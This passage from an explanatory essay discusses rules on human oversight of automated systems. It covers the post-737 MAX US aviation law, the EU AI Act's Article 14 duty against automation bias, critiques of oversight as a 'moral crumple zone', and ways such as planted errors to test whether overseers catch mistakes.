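A US law passed that December went further. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input, and it ordered an expert review of what designers assume about pilots' reactions. It also required new airliner designs approved after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. Congress then exempted two versions of the MAX that had missed the deadline. In return, Boeing had to add another check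 on the sensor readings and a way to silence a false stall warning.

No experiment has tested these changes together, but it is clear without one that comparing two sensors removes the fault behind both crashes. The rules on assumptions and alerts are harder to judge. They will help only if test pilots face the confusion that a real fault causes, which Boeing's test pilots did not.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

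The EU's AI Act instead makes people part of the safeguard for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or support judges. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it (automation bias). Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must make this oversight possible.

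Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start with the other high-risk rules in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The same amendment weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems, so companies must now support staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

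Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between the duty, which falls on providers, and the causes of the bias. Providers control the design and the instructions, but deployers, the organizations that use the system, control workload, training and working conditions. They also fear that providers will treat a notice in the manual as enough to meet the duty. The tests on professional crews suggest that such a notice would do very little to reduce the bias.

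They argue for a stricter reading of the EU AI Act, in which Articles 14 and 26(2) together require measures that actually make automation bias less likely. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This reading is reasonable, but no court has confirmed it. It could also push providers to design systems that encourage people to reject good advice, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance.

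Article 14 is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as face matching. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person would catch half of all false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 75 percent. If both look at the same convincing match and rely on the same score, the second person may add almost nothing, as with the pairs in the flight simulation.

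### Does the duty assign blame without the means?

Critics argue that a duty of human oversight can make someone responsible for errors they have no realistic way to detect. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person held responsible in this way a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) repeats both concerns and warns of "an illusion of control".

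The Uber crash in Tempe fits part of this description. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company. But she could realistically have detected the danger by watching the road. The criticism applies more strongly to someone who has no other information and only a minute to approve an AI system's written judgement.

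The main reply is that human oversight can work if the overseer has what the job requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over one's own actions (which fatigue can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. On this view, an organization fails in its duty if it withholds one of these and the overseer fails as a result.

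Before an agency uses a system, Green would require it to show evidence that people can oversee the system and to get its plan approved by the public or their representatives. This answers the objection better than a list of conditions does, because a reviewer with a stop button and a training certificate can meet the conditions and still be too tired to oversee the system well.

Proving a failure afterwards is hard because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, one bad decision can't establish automation bias. A court would therefore probably depend on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds each approval took. A more direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

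Planted errors work only when everyone agrees on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The overseer could reject the list because it fails the provider's test, or accept it because it would have passed with one more woman. EU discrimination law does not set a fixed percentage that would settle the matter.
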